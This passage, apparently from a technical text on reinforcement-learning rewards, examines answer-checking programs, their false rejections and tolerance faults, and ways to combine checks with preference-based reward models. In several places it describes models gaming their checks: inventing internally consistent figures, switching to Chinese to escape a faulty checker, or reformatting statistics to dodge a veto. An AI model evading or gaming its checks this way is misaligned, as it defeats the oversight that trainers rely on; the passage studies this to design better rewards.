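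This matters more for a model in training, because it can invent a test statistic, calculate the right p-value for it and pass a consistency check every time. Consistency rules would still catch carelessly invented figures, such as the impossible confidence interval in the AI judge experiment, but rewarding consistency alone could teach the model to invent figures more carefully.

A number can also be real but describe something other than what the text claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines this error in papers written by AI research agents, where the number may come from the agent's own results. A program that only checks whether the number appears in those results would miss the error. *Beyond fabrication* proposes a program that traces each number to its origin. For Northport, such a program would have to link the $80 to the line about cardholders.

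### Comparing an answer with a key

When a verifiable reward depends on matching a maths answer to a key, a program that only compares text will reject "0.5" if the key is "1/2". Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four answer-checking programs by rewriting correct answers in ways that couldn't change their value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection was therefore certainly a mistake, and nobody had to judge it. Xin also changed whole-number answers by one to see whether the programs would accept wrong answers.

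| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Off-by-one answers accepted when the key is 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Text cleaner from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which disagreed on half of the answers they both judged. Whitespace and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, caused 93% of the failures under the default setting, so a model could lose its reward by ending a correct answer with a full stop. Success rates for answers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the checker.

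The cascade's low score had a different cause. It accepted every equivalent answer it could process, but it crashed or gave up on the other 12.7%. Its serious fault is in the last column. It accepts an answer if the error is at most one ten-thousandth of the key:

|answer − key| / |key| ≤ 0.0001

When the key is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 is off by exactly the allowed fraction, one part in 10,000, so it passes. When the key is 9,999, an answer of 10,000 fails. By the same formula, a key of one million would allow an error of 100. The tolerance is sensible for a measured weight but wrong for a count or a sum in whole dollars. The cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000. Because most keys are small, it accepted only 16% of off-by-one answers overall, and a developer who saw only that average would not know that the errors were all on keys of 10,000 or more. In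 the arithmetic experiments described earlier, this kind of near-miss fault stopped models improving.

Xin tested the checkers on constructed answers and didn't train a model, so the rates in real training may differ. The results Gupta and Joshi collect from real outputs also suggest that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

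An AI grader handles differences in format better than a rule-based checker but can accept more wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. A good AI grader can do much better on a simple task. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that an open OpenAI model made only three mistakes on 273 constructed cases, all involving empty answers, and rejected all 36 numbers that were off by one. Thirty of those 36 came from AIME, a competition whose answers never exceed 999, so the test mostly leaves out the large numbers on which the cascade failed.

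All of these checkers rely on the answer key being right. When Findeis and colleagues compared their 116 hard word problems with public reports of errors in GSM8K, they found that two of the official answers were wrong. They then solved the rest by hand and found no more errors. On those two problems, the agent with tools had consistently preferred the correct answer, and the experiment had counted this as an error. Recomputation can therefore catch mistakes in the key, but only if somebody reviews the cases where the two disagree.

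### How a check should affect the reward

A developer can combine one of these checks with a reward model trained on human preferences by using the check as a veto, so that any answer that fails it gets the lowest reward, however much raters would like it. A veto suits errors that a program can identify with certainty, such as 500 micrograms converted to 5 milligrams. It works poorly with statcheck, because two in five of statcheck's flags may be mistaken.

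A veto also gives the model an incentive to avoid the check. Gupta and Joshi mention an experiment in which a checker rejected correct answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. A model facing a statcheck veto could switch to semicolons in its test statistics or leave them out. Recording "not checked" as a separate result would at least reveal this. The developer would still have to decide how to reward an unchecked number, since treating it as a pass encourages evasion and treating it as a failure penalizes ordinary prose.

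A second checker can reduce wrongful rejections. In one system that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small language model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. This raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. But a checker that sees only rejected answers can't correct wrong acceptances, and it may add more by approving answers that the rules were right to reject. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody reported how often this happened in that system.

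Another way to use a check is to show it to the rater as evidence. A rating tool could print the conversion of 20 pounds to 9.07 kg and the resulting 136 mg beside the answer's 300 mg. The rater can then decide whether the check applies, which matters for corrected p-values and averaged scores. Apple's evaluation agent does this with an AI judge in place of the rater. As with any aid, some raters will ignore the calculation, and others will trust it when it is wrong. Fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind suggest that the tool should show the working without a verdict.

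Even with better labels, the reward model learns which answer won and then scores new answers without the conversion that helped the rater. It may learn to give lower scores to any answer that states a dose, or to answers worded like the ones that lost, without being able to distinguish 136 from 300. To prevent this, the developer would have to run the check during training as well and either give its output to the reward model or add it to the reward directly.

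Adding it directly makes the check one part of a score:

reward = preference score − w × (1 if the check fails, 0 if it doesn't)

In the earlier example, a precise-looking wrong answer led a plain correct one by 0.41. The check reduces that lead by w × J on average, where w is the weight of the penalty and J is again the share of wrong answers it flags minus the share of correct ones it flags. For statcheck, J is about 0.52 − 0.02 = 0.5, counting the results it can't read, so the correct answer comes out ahead on average only if w is more than 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. A very large w would act like a veto on any answer the check flags.

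An unreliable check works better as a score than as a strict filter. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained without an answer key, on the majority vote of its own answers. When a tool-based checker approved an answer, that answer was correct only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving extra weight to the votes it approved still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using the checker as a strict filter made the results worse.

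The average of 0.5 is misleading if the check misses the same errors every time. Statcheck catches nearly every mismatched p-value in the standard format but none in a table it can't read. J is zero for errors in those tables, so no weight, however large, can reduce the precise-looking wrong answer's lead of 0.41. People could find such errors most directly by working out the figures themselves for a random sample of answers, provided the sample includes some that passed every automatic check.
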